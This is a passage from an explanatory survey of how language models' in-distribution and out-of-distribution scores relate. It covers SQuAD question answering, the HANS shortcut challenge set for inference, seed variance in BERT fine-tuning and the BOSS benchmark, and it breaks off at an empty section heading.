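| Few-shot fine-tuning with a new output layer | 16 to 1,024 | Close to the baseline |
| Few-shot prompt fine-tuning | 16 to 1,024 | Above it |
| In-context learning | 1 or 4, in the prompt | Well above it |
| Zero-shot use | None | Well above it |

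Prompt fine-tuning on the full training set also seems to keep some of the advantage, although Awadalla and colleagues list only the few-shot version among their main exceptions. Among the few-shot models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B were the most robust. They were also the only ones with more than a billion parameters, so the testbed results cannot separate the effect of size from that of architecture.

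High effective robustness did not produce the best scores on new data. The best fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, but the two had similar averages on the other datasets. As an invented example, suppose the baseline gives OOD scores of 58 and 70 for SQuAD scores of 82 and 93. A fine-tuned model on the baseline that scores 93 on SQuAD then scores 70 on the other datasets. An in-context model that scores 82 on SQuAD and also scores 70 on the other datasets has an effective robustness of 12 points, but choosing it over the fine-tuned model would not improve performance on the new data.

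Some of the difference on SQuAD may come from the test conditions. For in-context learning, the researchers cut each test passage to 200 tokens (words or parts of words), which can remove the sentence that contains the answer. This would lower scores on any dataset with long passages, so it is hard to say which way the cut biases the comparison.

Some datasets also differ from the 15-dataset average. On the new Wikipedia questions, every kind of model lay close to the diagonal, which left little room for differences in robustness. Among the zero-shot and in-context models, only GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT model kept their advantage on SearchQA, the *Jeopardy!* dataset. The trend for fine-tuned models was also flatter there, so gains on SQuAD carried over less. On DROP, which requires reasoning over the details of a paragraph, scores rose much faster once models passed about 70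 F1 on SQuAD, so a single straight line would fit poorly on both sides of that point.

### Why more SQuAD examples reduce effective robustness

Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models with a prompt on 16 SQuAD examples, then 32, and so on up to 1,024, repeating each run with three random samples. As the number of examples increased, SQuAD scores rose and average effective robustness fell.

A model's effective robustness can fall while its scores on the other datasets rise. To continue the invented example, suppose a model scores 60 on SQuAD and 55 on the other datasets after 16 examples. After 1,024 examples, it scores 82 on SQuAD and 62 on the others. Its OOD score has risen by 7 points, but the baseline predicts a rise of 13 points for a 22-point gain on SQuAD, so its effective robustness has fallen from 10 to 4.

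A plausible reason is that SQuAD examples teach some things that are useful everywhere and some that mostly help on SQuAD, such as how much detail its reference answers include. A pretrained GPT model can already find answers in a passage to some extent, so more of what it learns from further examples may be specific to SQuAD. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a dataset-specific pattern from natural language inference. In SNLI, the word "cat" tends to go with the label "contradiction", which a model cannot learn if it never sees the word in SNLI's training data.

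With a BERT model, prompt fine-tuning improved average robustness when there were few training examples. The gain was essentially gone by about 1,000 examples for natural language inference and about 130 for sentiment analysis, the task of telling positive reviews from negative ones.

The most detailed evidence on this process comes from image classification. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tested models after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Pretrained models rose above the line until partway through fine-tuning, then fell back towards it, even though their ID and OOD accuracies were both still rising. Networks that started from random weights never rose noticeably above the line. The pattern held across learning rates and loss functions, and it held whether training updated the whole network or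 only its last layer.

Peak effective robustness was higher for larger models and for those pretrained on larger, more varied data. On ImageNetV2, a reproduction of the ImageNet test set, effective robustness disappeared by the end of fine-tuning, but some remained on two other shifted test sets, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Full fine-tuning therefore doesn't always bring a model all the way back to the line.

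### Training on several datasets

If training on one dataset makes a model too specific to it, training on several should help. Miller and colleagues tested this with models from the 2019 MRQA shared task. Entrants in this competition trained models on six question answering datasets, including SQuAD, and were scored on 12 others. Miller and colleagues ran these models on their own four test sets and compared the results with the line for SQuAD leaderboard models.

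The best of them, Delphi, lay substantially above the line on Reddit and Amazon and scored higher there than any SQuAD leaderboard model. Its robustness is more useful than that of the in-context models because it comes with a better score on the new data. But many of the other entrants stayed near the line despite having the same five additional datasets. The models that benefited tended to have high SQuAD scores.

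Extra data can evidently help, but how a model uses the data must matter too. Miller and colleagues could not say what set Delphi apart, because competition entries differ in many ways at once. Finding out would require training one model with and without the extra datasets while keeping everything else fixed.

### Real robustness, specialisation or the wrong axis?

There are three main explanations for the models above the line: pretraining makes them robust, fine-tuning makes the other models too specialised, or SQuAD is the wrong horizontal axis for a model that never trained on it. The first two could both be true, since fine-tuning could remove robustness that pretraining supplied. If the third is true, much of the effect is an artefact of the plot.

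The image results give the best evidence that pretrained models really are different. Mania and Sra's explanation of the linear trend requires that stronger models get right nearly everything that weaker ones do. Andreassen and colleagues found that this fails for models with high effective robustness. One pretrained model correctly classified about 10% of the ImageNet test images that every model in the standard testbed got wrong. These 237 images were spread over 198 classes, and the researchers found no pattern when they inspected them by hand. Pretraining had apparently changed which images were difficult, and a badly chosen axis could not explain that change.

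In question answering, however, more pretraining does not reliably lift fine-tuned models above the line. Liu and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. Models pretrained on more text needed fewer SQuAD examples to reach a given score, but their average robustness was not significantly different. Robustness did improve on BioASQ, the medical dataset, and it improved on average in natural language inference and sentiment analysis.

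Specialisation accounts well for the decline in effective robustness during fine-tuning. The decline probably has more to do with what the model learns from the new data than with forgetting what it learned before. Andreassen and colleagues tested the role of forgetting by fine-tuning a network pretrained on ImageNet. By the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy had dropped from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet examples into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but preserved no additional effective robustness.

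The axis explanation is that a zero-shot model may sit above the line only because it lacks the extra SQuAD points that come from training on SQuAD. The horizontal axis measures in-distribution performance for a model fine-tuned on SQuAD, but SQuAD is an unfamiliar dataset for a zero-shot model. The MRQA models raise the same problem in a milder form, because SQuAD was only one of their six training datasets.

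*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* reports a result that supports this view. OLMo-7B, a language model, was tested at different stages of pretraining without fine-tuning, and its ID and OOD scores had only a weak linear correlation. Fine-tuning on SQuAD seems to make a line likely by giving models a common training distribution, rather than only moving them along an existing line.

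The number of SQuAD examples does not fully explain which models leave the baseline. Few-shot models with a new output layer were trained on as few examples as the prompt fine-tuned models, yet they stayed close to the baseline. This may be because a new output layer has to learn how to mark an answer from SQuAD alone, while a prompt draws on abilities the model already has. If so, whether a model leaves the baseline would depend on how much of its skill comes from SQuAD, which the number of examples only roughly indicates.

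Liu and colleagues give two further reasons for doubt. Larger BERT models needed fewer SQuAD examples than smaller ones to reach a given score, but they were no more robust on average in question answering. In inference and sentiment analysis, zero-shot models had seen no ID examples, yet they lay on or below the trend for prompt fine-tuning. If avoiding ID data were enough to raise effective robustness, the zero-shot models should have had the most. They may still have been above the trend for standard fine-tuning, which is lower when there are few examples.

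Specialisation is therefore the best-supported explanation for the fall in effective robustness as training continues. How far zero-shot models sit above the line probably reflects both real robustness and the choice of SQuAD as the reference dataset. Repeating the experiment with a different reference dataset could separate the two effects. Awadalla and colleagues used only SQuAD, which they name as a limitation.

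### Newer comparisons of prompts and fine-tuning

The question answering testbed compared in-context models that had seen at most four examples with fine-tuned models, most of which had seen the whole training set, so the method and the amount of data changed together. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) gave large pretrained models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. In-context learning still generalised more flexibly overall.

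Their tests examined which conclusions a model can draw from what it has learned, such as reversing a stated relation, rather than how it performs when moved from one real dataset to another. Fine-tuned models could also make some reversals when these were part of a larger body of knowledge. Still, the result makes it less likely that the in-context models' advantage comes only from having seen less data.

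*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used formal languages, which are artificial sets of strings defined by exact rules. The ID distribution is clear for both fine-tuning and in-context learning, because the researchers specify the language whose samples the model learns from. When the test strings came from the same language, most models did worse with up to 32 examples in the prompt than after fine-tuning. On increasingly different languages, the two methods performed almost equally.

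This resembles the top of the question answering testbed, where fine-tuning also brought a large advantage on the ID data and almost none elsewhere. Because the axis is not in dispute here, this result is some of the clearest evidence that the extra ID performance from fine-tuning can be specific to the training distribution. But artificial strings are very different from questions about real text, and the experiment did not fit a trend across a large testbed.

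Lampinen and Chaudhry also propose a way to make fine-tuning generalise better. They have a model draw inferences from the training material in context, then fine-tune on the material and those inferences together. This improved generalisation in their tests. If it also worked for question answering, a model could keep the high SQuAD score that fine-tuning provides and still be above the line. Neither the fully fine-tuned nor the in-context models of 2022 did both.

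## Why does accuracy on inference challenge sets stay flat and then rise?

On HANS, a challenge set for natural language inference, weak and middling models all score about 50%, however much they differ on ordinary test questions. Accuracy then rises steeply among stronger models, so plotting HANS accuracy against ordinary test accuracy gives a bent curve instead of a line. Unlike the question answering datasets, which changed the source of the text or the way questions were collected, HANS was deliberately built so that known shortcuts give the wrong answer on half of its items.

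### Inference and its shortcuts

Each natural language inference item pairs a premise with a hypothesis and is labeled "entailment" (the hypothesis follows from the premise), "contradiction" or "neutral". The most widely used dataset for this task is MNLI, which has about 393,000 training examples from crowd workers and covers several genres of text. The labels of its official test set are not public, so researchers usually report accuracy on a validation set built in the same way, which is the ID score for a model fine-tuned on MNLI.

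In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were getting many MNLI questions right without working out what the sentences meant. They identified three shortcuts that each lead a model to answer "entailment".

| Shortcut | Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is... | Shortcut is right | Shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up entirely of words from the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
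| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

The constituent shortcut is a special case of the subsequence shortcut, which is itself a special case of lexical overlap.

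MNLI's training data favors learning these rules. It has 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the contradicting examples, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these 133 with a second shortcut about negation and keep the first.

HANS has 30,000 items, 10,000 for each shortcut. They come from sentence templates with slots for nouns and verbs. Each shortcut has five templates that support it and five that contradict it. HANS uses only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences. A model that always follows the shortcuts answers "entailment" on every item, which is correct for half of them, so it scores 50%, the same as expected from random guessing.

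### The first models and the people

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. Averaging their results over the three shortcuts gives the following accuracies.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | HANS, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPINN (uses a parse tree) | 67% | 95% | 6% | 51% |
| Decomposable Attention (ignores word order) | 72% | 99% | 2% | 50% |
| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77% | 99% | 1% | 50% |
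| BERT (pretrained) | 84% | 97% | 12% | 55% |

HANS accuracy varies by about five points across models whose MNLI accuracy varies by 17. The two middle columns show that the models are not guessing at random, since they are almost perfect on one half of HANS and almost always wrong on the other.

People found HANS harder than MNLI but did not make this kind of error. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. Their accuracy on HANS was almost the same for entailment examples (75%) and non-entailment examples (77%). Three linguists who had not seen HANS before averaged 97%.

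BERT and ESIM could learn the task from suitable examples. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new items from the HANS templates to the MNLI training data, making it about 8% larger, both models scored at or near 100% on every part of HANS. Their MNLI accuracy rose by only 0.3 points each. Decomposable Attention still got only 26% of the non-entailed lexical overlap items right, because it ignores word order and so cannot distinguish who visited whom. But this training makes HANS an ID test set, so the near-perfect scores don't show that the models had become robust to a shift.

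### Where the curve turns

In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) fine-tuned a wider range of pretrained models on MNLI. They used two training programs, a standard one from the software company Hugging Face and one of their own. The table gives average accuracies over several runs.

| Model | Parameters | MNLI, standard | HANS, standard | MNLI, own | HANS, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
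| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 64.5% | 50.0% | 67.4% | 50.0% |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 million | 72.3% | 51.0% | 76.3% | 52.3% |
| BERT-small | 29.1 million | 76.5% | 50.4% | 78.4% | 51.1% |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 million | 79.6% | 51.0% | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 83.7% | 54.0% | 84.0% | 69.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 85.9% | 72.0% | 86.5% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 87.5% | 73.1% | 87.5% | 77.7% |
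| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90.3% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 82.1% |

With the researchers' own program, going from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium adds 12.6 points on MNLI but only two on HANS. Going from BERT-medium to BERT-base adds another four points on MNLI and 17 on HANS. A straight line fitted to the whole table would be too steep for the weak models and too shallow where HANS accuracy starts to rise. The probit scale doesn't fix this, because it maps 50% to zero and the first four models still lie on a nearly flat line.

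The point where challenge-set accuracy starts to rise depends on details of training that barely affect the MNLI score. BERT-base scores about 84% on MNLI with either program, but 54% on HANS with one and 69% with the other. Bhargava and colleagues note that previously published HANS scores for this model ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%.

Size alone doesn't determine the turn either. ALBERT, a variant of BERT that reuses weights across several layers, scored around 70% on HANS in versions with 11 and 17 million parameters, fewer than BERT-small has. RoBERTa-base matched BERT-large with about a third as many parameters. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, but its developers pretrained it on about ten times as much text.

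RoBERTa-large also relies on shortcuts more than its score of 82% suggests. If it gets nearly all the entailment items right, that score means it gets about 64% of the non-entailment items right. It therefore still gives the shortcut's answer on roughly a third of the items designed to expose the shortcut. RoBERTa-large dates from 2019, and far larger current models could score close to 100%, although HANS has been public since 2019 and may be in their pretraining data.

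### The rare examples behind the rise

The best explanation for the rise comes from Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They argue that pretraining does not teach a model to handle patterns absent from its task data. It helps the model learn from the few examples that contradict a shortcut. By their count, MNLI contains 727 non-entailment examples in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. (The count of 261 by McCoy and colleagues evidently uses a narrower criterion.)

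Tu and colleagues tested this by removing non-entailment examples from the training data, starting with those that had the most word overlap. Once they had removed 6.4%, most pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of examples at random did not cause this drop.

The same examples explain the effect of longer fine-tuning. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, its MNLI accuracy levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. The average error on high-overlap non-entailment examples fell more slowly than on the whole training set, and took more than 15 passes to approach zero. With longer training, BERT-base reached 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in earlier work, while its MNLI score was only half a point higher. A developer who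 stops training when the ID score stops improving would miss most of this gain.

Tu and colleagues also found a case where accuracy on the challenge set hardly rises. They trained models to recognise paraphrases on Quora Question Pairs (QQP) and tested them on PAWS, which contains pairs with nearly the same words in a different order, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" Going from a BERT model without pretraining to RoBERTa-base raised accuracy from 83.0% to 91.5% on QQP, but only from 40.6% to 42.6% on PAWS.

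QQP also has counterexamples, but only 247 of them, and the pattern is harder to learn. Models trained directly on about 12,000 challenge examples all quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences are longer and more complex, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 in HANS. Whether accuracy on a challenge set rises therefore depends on how many relevant counterexamples the training data contain and how many the model needs.

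Training BERT-base on several other sentence-pair datasets alongside QQP, its main training set, raised its PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 counterexamples from QQP eliminated most of this gain, lowering the score to 38.2%, whereas removing 228 random examples lowered it only to 44.3%. The additional data mainly helped the model make use of counterexamples already in QQP.

### The arithmetic of a steep slope

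A small calculation shows why learning rare examples can barely change one score and transform the other. Let $q$ be the share of ID examples that contradict the shortcut, and $s$ the share of those that the model gets right. Let $A$ be the accuracy points that the model earns on all other ID examples. If the model gets every entailment item right on a balanced challenge set, then

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}} = A + qs, \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{challenge}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}ts,$$

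where $t$ measures how much of the skill transfers to the challenge set, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it.

Suppose, for illustration, that $q$ is 2% and $t$ is 1. A model that always follows the shortcut has $s = 0$ and scores 50% on the challenge set. Learning to handle all the counterexamples adds at most two points on the ID set but 50 points on the challenge set, a slope of 25. Improving on the other examples raises $A$ but leaves the challenge score at 50%, a slope of zero. A group of models that improve first on common examples and only later on rare ones will therefore trace a flat stretch and then a steep one.

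For MNLI, 2% is a high estimate, since the 727 examples are less than 0.2% of the training set. That share would give a slope of about 270, but the measured slopes are far lower. With Bhargava and colleagues' program, for instance, moving from BERT-base to RoBERTa-large raises accuracy by 13 points on HANS and six on MNLI. The formula allows for this because better models also improve on ordinary examples. If HANS-like examples are equally rare in the validation set, they can account for at most 0.2 of those six MNLI points.

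The assumption of full transfer is also too strong. McCoy and colleagues tested it by adding HANS-like training items again, but this time they left out some templates and tested BERT on those. Its accuracy on sentences with subject and object exchanged rose from 0% to 100%, although it had seen no such items in training. Its accuracy on non-entailed passives stayed at 0%. When the researchers included passives that don't entail the hypothesis but left out those that do, BERT's accuracy on the omitted passives fell from 100% to 0%. It had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means non-entailment.

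Transfer from MNLI's own counterexamples is also uneven. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples concern lexical overlap, the category where Tu and colleagues found the largest gains. Their BERT-base averaged 75.8% on the lexical overlap part of HANS, 59.1% on the constituent part and 52.7% on the subsequence part.

HANS also fails Mania and Sra's condition that a shift should change the frequency of each group of examples by only a limited factor. The HANS-like group makes up less than 0.2% of MNLI but half of HANS, so its share is more than 250 times larger in HANS. The reproduced SQuAD and ImageNet test sets had no comparable change.

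### One model, a hundred results

If the counterexamples affect the ID score so little, models with the same ID score could have different HANS scores. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights. Only the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples varied.

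On MNLI, the 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the validation examples, and all 100 were right on 66% of them. On the non-entailed lexical overlap items of HANS, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% and averaged 28%. On the simplest of these items, where the subject and object are swapped, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

The models varied mostly on the non-entailed lexical overlap items. They all did well on entailed items and badly on non-entailed items for the other two shortcuts, scoring at most 14% on subsequence items and 24% on constituent items. Averaging over all of HANS hides much of the difference between runs, because non-entailed lexical overlap items make up one sixth of the set and their 50-point range would move the overall score by only about eight points.

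The arithmetic above makes this spread less surprising. If HANS-like examples are as rare in MNLI's validation set as in its training set, about 18 of the 9,815 validation examples are HANS-like. A model that got all 18 right would score only 0.2 points higher than one that got them all wrong, so most of the 1.2-point range on MNLI must come from something else.

A plot of these 100 models would be a poor test for a linear trend in any case, because a correlation is hard to see when one of the variables barely varies. Statisticians call this range restriction. Suppose that HANS accuracy follows a line with slope $b$ plus random scatter with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, and that MNLI accuracy has standard deviation $\sigma_x$ in the testbed. Then

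$$R^2 = \frac{b^2\sigma_x^2}{b^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

With an invented slope of 2 and a scatter of 4 points around the line, R² is 0.90 if the testbed's MNLI scores have a standard deviation of 6 points. If their standard deviation is 0.2 points, R² drops to 0.01, although the line and the scatter are the same. The values 0.2 and 4 are realistic, since Bhargava and colleagues report them as the standard deviations on MNLI and HANS for 16 runs of BERT-base.

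The lack of a trend among runs that differ only in random seed therefore doesn't refute a trend across stronger and weaker models. But challenge-set accuracy does vary widely between seeds, which matters to anyone choosing one of these models. It also means that a single run per architecture is not enough to locate a point on the curve.

### Separate regions of the loss surface

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) asked why some of these 100 runs relied more on word overlap than others. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of error on the training data. If each possible setting of the weights is a point on a map and the loss is the height there, training is a walk downhill. Two models with equally low loss may lie in the same valley or in different ones.

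The researchers tested this by mixing the weights of two trained models, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, in varying proportions,

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

and measuring the loss of each mixture on MNLI's validation set. A rise in the middle means that a ridge separates the two models. They compared the five best and the five worst models on non-entailed lexical overlap. Mixtures of two good models showed no such ridge, and neither did mixtures of two bad ones. Between a good model and a bad one, there usually was a ridge.

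Sorting all 100 models by the size of the ridges between them gave one large group and a small group of 12. The large group's average in-distribution accuracy, on MNLI, was only half a point higher (84.4% against 83.9%), but its average on the non-entailed lexical overlap items in HANS was about 20 points higher (30.1% against 9.6%). Even within this narrow range of MNLI accuracy, the two accuracies were positively correlated.

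On non-entailed constituent items, the correlation was negative. Models that did better on them tended to belong to the small group and to have lower MNLI scores. Juneja and colleagues suggest that the large group has learned to use grammatical structure, which helps with lexical overlap but also makes the constituent shortcut available. The small group treats a sentence more like an unordered collection of words. The large group is therefore "generalizing", as they call it, only relative to the small group. It has its own shortcut and still scores well below the 50% that guessing would give.

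Longer fine-tuning can raise average accuracy without moving every model into the better group. In a similar experiment on QQP, models near the boundary between the groups sometimes moved into the better one as training continued, but models deep inside either group moved further into it.

The separate regions may be specific to BERT. Fine-tuned RoBERTa models did much better on lexical overlap and did not form clear groups. Training BERT's output layer before training the whole network also made the groups much less distinct. The ridges help explain why runs of BERT-base differ so much, but the rise across stronger models doesn't depend on them.

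### Does HANS measure shortcuts or rare grammar?

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) argues that a model can score low on HANS even if it doesn't rely much on word overlap elsewhere. Many of the non-entailment items in HANS require grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as passives or adverbs like "probably". A model may fail on these items because it has not learned how such constructions affect inference.

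They compared HANS with ordinary MNLI validation examples in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words also occur in the premise.

| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | High-overlap MNLI, entailment | High-overlap MNLI, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

On HANS, RoBERTa-large appears to depend heavily on the shortcut, but on high-overlap MNLI examples the difference between the two labels is only 3.5 points.

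Joshi and colleagues connect this to two kinds of shortcut. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a film review is positive, so researchers can test a model by changing the name and checking that its answer stays the same. Word overlap is relevant to entailment, because replacing a word in an entailed hypothesis often changes the correct label, so a good model should use overlap but not rely on it alone. To test this, researchers must keep the overlap and change something else, and the result then also depends on how the model handles that change.

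The objection is right that a HANS score greatly overstates how often a model will go wrong on everyday high-overlap sentences. But the MNLI examples are an easier test of the shortcut, because up to a fifth of the hypothesis words can be new, and one new word may be enough to reveal the answer. Negation can also reveal it, as it does in about half of the contradicting cases that McCoy and colleagues counted in the training set.

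Rare grammar also cannot explain why the errors are so one-sided. BERT-base answers "entailment" almost every time, whereas a model that simply didn't understand a construction might be expected to make mistakes in both directions. Some of the grammar is also common. Recognising that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer visited the doctor" requires only telling a subject from an object, yet the 100 BERT models averaged 19% on such items. HANS also uses only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions.

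Bhargava and colleagues found a similar bias outside HANS. They took MNLI training examples on which BERT-base and RoBERTa-base had low confidence, and inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced characters in some of the words. Accuracy on entailment examples rose by 12 to 36 points and accuracy on contradictions fell by 8 to 29, even though these changes reduce word overlap and so might be expected to produce fewer "entailment" answers. Both models seem to default to "entailment" when they cannot interpret the input.

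The two readings of HANS are therefore compatible. Unfamiliar grammar makes the model uncertain, and the model then uses the overlap shortcut to choose an answer. Where accuracy is flat, models use the shortcut almost every time. Accuracy could later rise because models handle the grammar better, rely less on overlap, or both, and the HANS score alone is not enough to tell which.

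## What patterns appear when many language tasks are compared?

Across 15 pairs of language datasets, ID and OOD scores rise together along a straight line in eight cases. In three cases the line steepens partway, in three it falls before it rises, and in one it falls throughout. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found these patterns in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* using BOSS, a benchmark that applies the same procedure to five language tasks. Several departures from a straight line are partly due to the choice of datasets, the axes or the balance of labels.

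### Choosing hard datasets

BOSS has one ID dataset and three OOD datasets for each task. The ID dataset had to be large and varied. For natural language inference, Yuan and colleagues chose MNLI over SNLI because MNLI covers ten genres of written and spoken English, while SNLI is built on image captions.

The OOD datasets had to come from different sources, differ from the ID dataset in meaning, and cause a large drop in performance. To compare meanings, the researchers used SimCSE, a model that turns texts into vectors, and scored the similarity of each pair of datasets, where identical datasets score 100. To measure the drop, they trained a model on the ID dataset and tested it on the remaining candidates.

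This last rule excluded SQuAD-Shifts, the four test sets on which question answering models follow such clear linear trends. A model trained on SQuAD scored 89.0 F1 on them, so Yuan and colleagues judged the shift too easy. They kept AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote to fool models trained on SQuAD, because the same model scored only 51.2 on it. AdversarialQA's similarity to SQuAD is 96, well above the 73.5 at which they rejected Natural Questions, but they exempted such adversarial datasets from the similarity test.

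The table gives the scores of one fully fine-tuned model per task. For every task except named entity recognition, the model is a version of T5, a pretrained language model that writes its answers as text. Named entity recognition uses a version of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT.

| Task | ID dataset | OOD datasets | Reported pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Amazon reviews, 90.9 | DynaSent 47.4, SemEval 49.9, SST 75.2 | Straight, rising |
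| Named entity recognition | Few-NERD, 79.9 | CoNLL 69.1, E-NER 48.0, WNUT 45.5 | Straight, rising |
| Toxicity detection | Civil Comments, 87.2 | Implicit Hate 63.8, ToxiGen 68.8 | Straight, rising |
| Toxicity detection | Civil Comments, 87.2 | AdvCivil 57.5 | Falling |
| Question answering | SQuAD, 93.1 | AdversarialQA 51.2, NewsQA 63.8, SearchQA 37.5 | Rising, then steeper |
| Natural language inference | MNLI, 89.4 | ANLI 36.2, ContractNLI 37.1, WANLI 63.3 | V-shaped |

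Because of the selection rule, we can't use the table to estimate how common each pattern is among ordinary shifts. Large drops have several causes. The SST labels, for instance, come from cutting a continuous sentiment score into bins, and the entity datasets use different categories that the researchers had to map onto one another. A model can score lower on such data because the labelling conventions differ, even if it handles the text equally well.

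### Four ways to vary a model

To get models with a wide range of ID scores, Yuan and colleagues varied four quantities:

- the size of the model (small, base or large)
- the number of training examples, with five random samples for each number
- the number of weights that training could change
- the length of training, with a test after every tenth of the first pass through the data and after each later pass.

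The plots include results from before any training, when the models had learned nothing about the task. They also mix differences between finished models with the progress of a single model during training, whereas the SQuAD leaderboard models were all finished systems. The researchers removed outliers by hand to make the fits clearer, so the closeness of the remaining points to the lines is weak evidence of a tight relationship.

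One linear trend appears in named entity recognition, where a model marks names in a text and sorts them into types such as people, places and organizations. Few-NERD consists of sentences from Wikipedia, and WNUT of posts from sites such as YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Scores on WNUT rise with scores on Few-NERD but stay below the diagonal, where the two scores would be equal. Of the three out-of-distribution datasets for this task, CoNLL, which contains Reuters news, is closest to the diagonal and WNUT is furthest from it. Yuan and colleagues conclude that progress on Few-NERD carries over most easily to CoNLL and least easily to WNUT.

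Sentiment analysis fits the "straight" category less well. Each of its plots has two lines. The shallow one starts at about 60% ID accuracy and mainly fits the small models, and the steeper one starts at about 85% and fits the larger models. Yuan and colleagues count this as straight because both lines rise. One could equally group it with question answering, where the slope also increases as models improve.

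The three plots for each task also almost always show the same pattern. They share an ID dataset and the same trained models, so the 15 plots are closer to five independent observations. For example, if the inference plots had used a different ID dataset, all three V shapes might have looked different.

Training methods meant to improve robustness made little difference. Of the five that Yuan and colleagues tested, only FreeLB helped on more than half of the datasets. Large language models that learned from a prompt departed from the usual relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, given a few Amazon reviews as examples, scored 84.6 on Amazon and 74.9 on DynaSent, compared with 90.9 and 47.4 for the fine-tuned model. Yuan and colleagues caution that such models may have seen the OOD datasets during pretraining.

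### The V shape and the level of chance

ANLI has the same three labels as MNLI, but crowd workers wrote its hypotheses over three rounds to fool trained models. As MNLI accuracy increases, ANLI accuracy first falls and then rises. Yuan and colleagues explain this with a "distractor task", an easier task that a model can learn instead of the intended one, which here would be using word overlap or another shortcut. Moderately accurate models are good enough to learn the distractor, which hurts them on ANLI, and stronger models learn to ignore it.

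However, ANLI accuracy stays between about 28% and 38% across the whole V, and guessing gives 33%. An untrained model starts near 33% on both datasets, loses about five points on ANLI as it learns MNLI, and ends only slightly above chance on ANLI. ANLI accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a model can do inference over most of the plot.

The dip is too large to be sampling noise. ANLI's test set has 3,200 items, so the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy of 33% is about ±1.6 points. But the way ANLI was made could produce a dip by itself. If crowd workers look for items that a trained model gets wrong, similar models should also do worse than chance on those items, whatever the reason for the errors. ImageNet-A, the set of images that ResNet-50 got wrong, bent the trend in image classification in a similar way. If the distractor explanation is right, the errors should also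 be concentrated on items where word overlap points to the wrong label, but a plot of overall accuracy cannot show this.

The rise on the right is more convincing because it continues in a larger model. After full fine-tuning, T5-3B, which has about three billion parameters, scored 90.6% on MNLI and 46.0% on ANLI. It scored 1.2 points higher on MNLI than the model in the table, but 9.8 points higher on ANLI. This resembles the late, steep rise on HANS.

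The V on ContractNLI, a set of legal contracts, has a different problem. Without any training on inference examples from BOSS, T5-3B and a related model, T0-3B, both scored exactly 46.29% on it, probably because both gave nearly every contract the same label, which is correct 46% of the time. The fine-tuned model scored lower, at 37.1%. On a set with such uneven labels, accuracy can fall and rise simply because models change which label they give most often. WANLI is the best evidence for a V-shaped relation in inference, since the fine-tuned model scored 63.3% there, well above chance.

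### Is the bend in question answering real?

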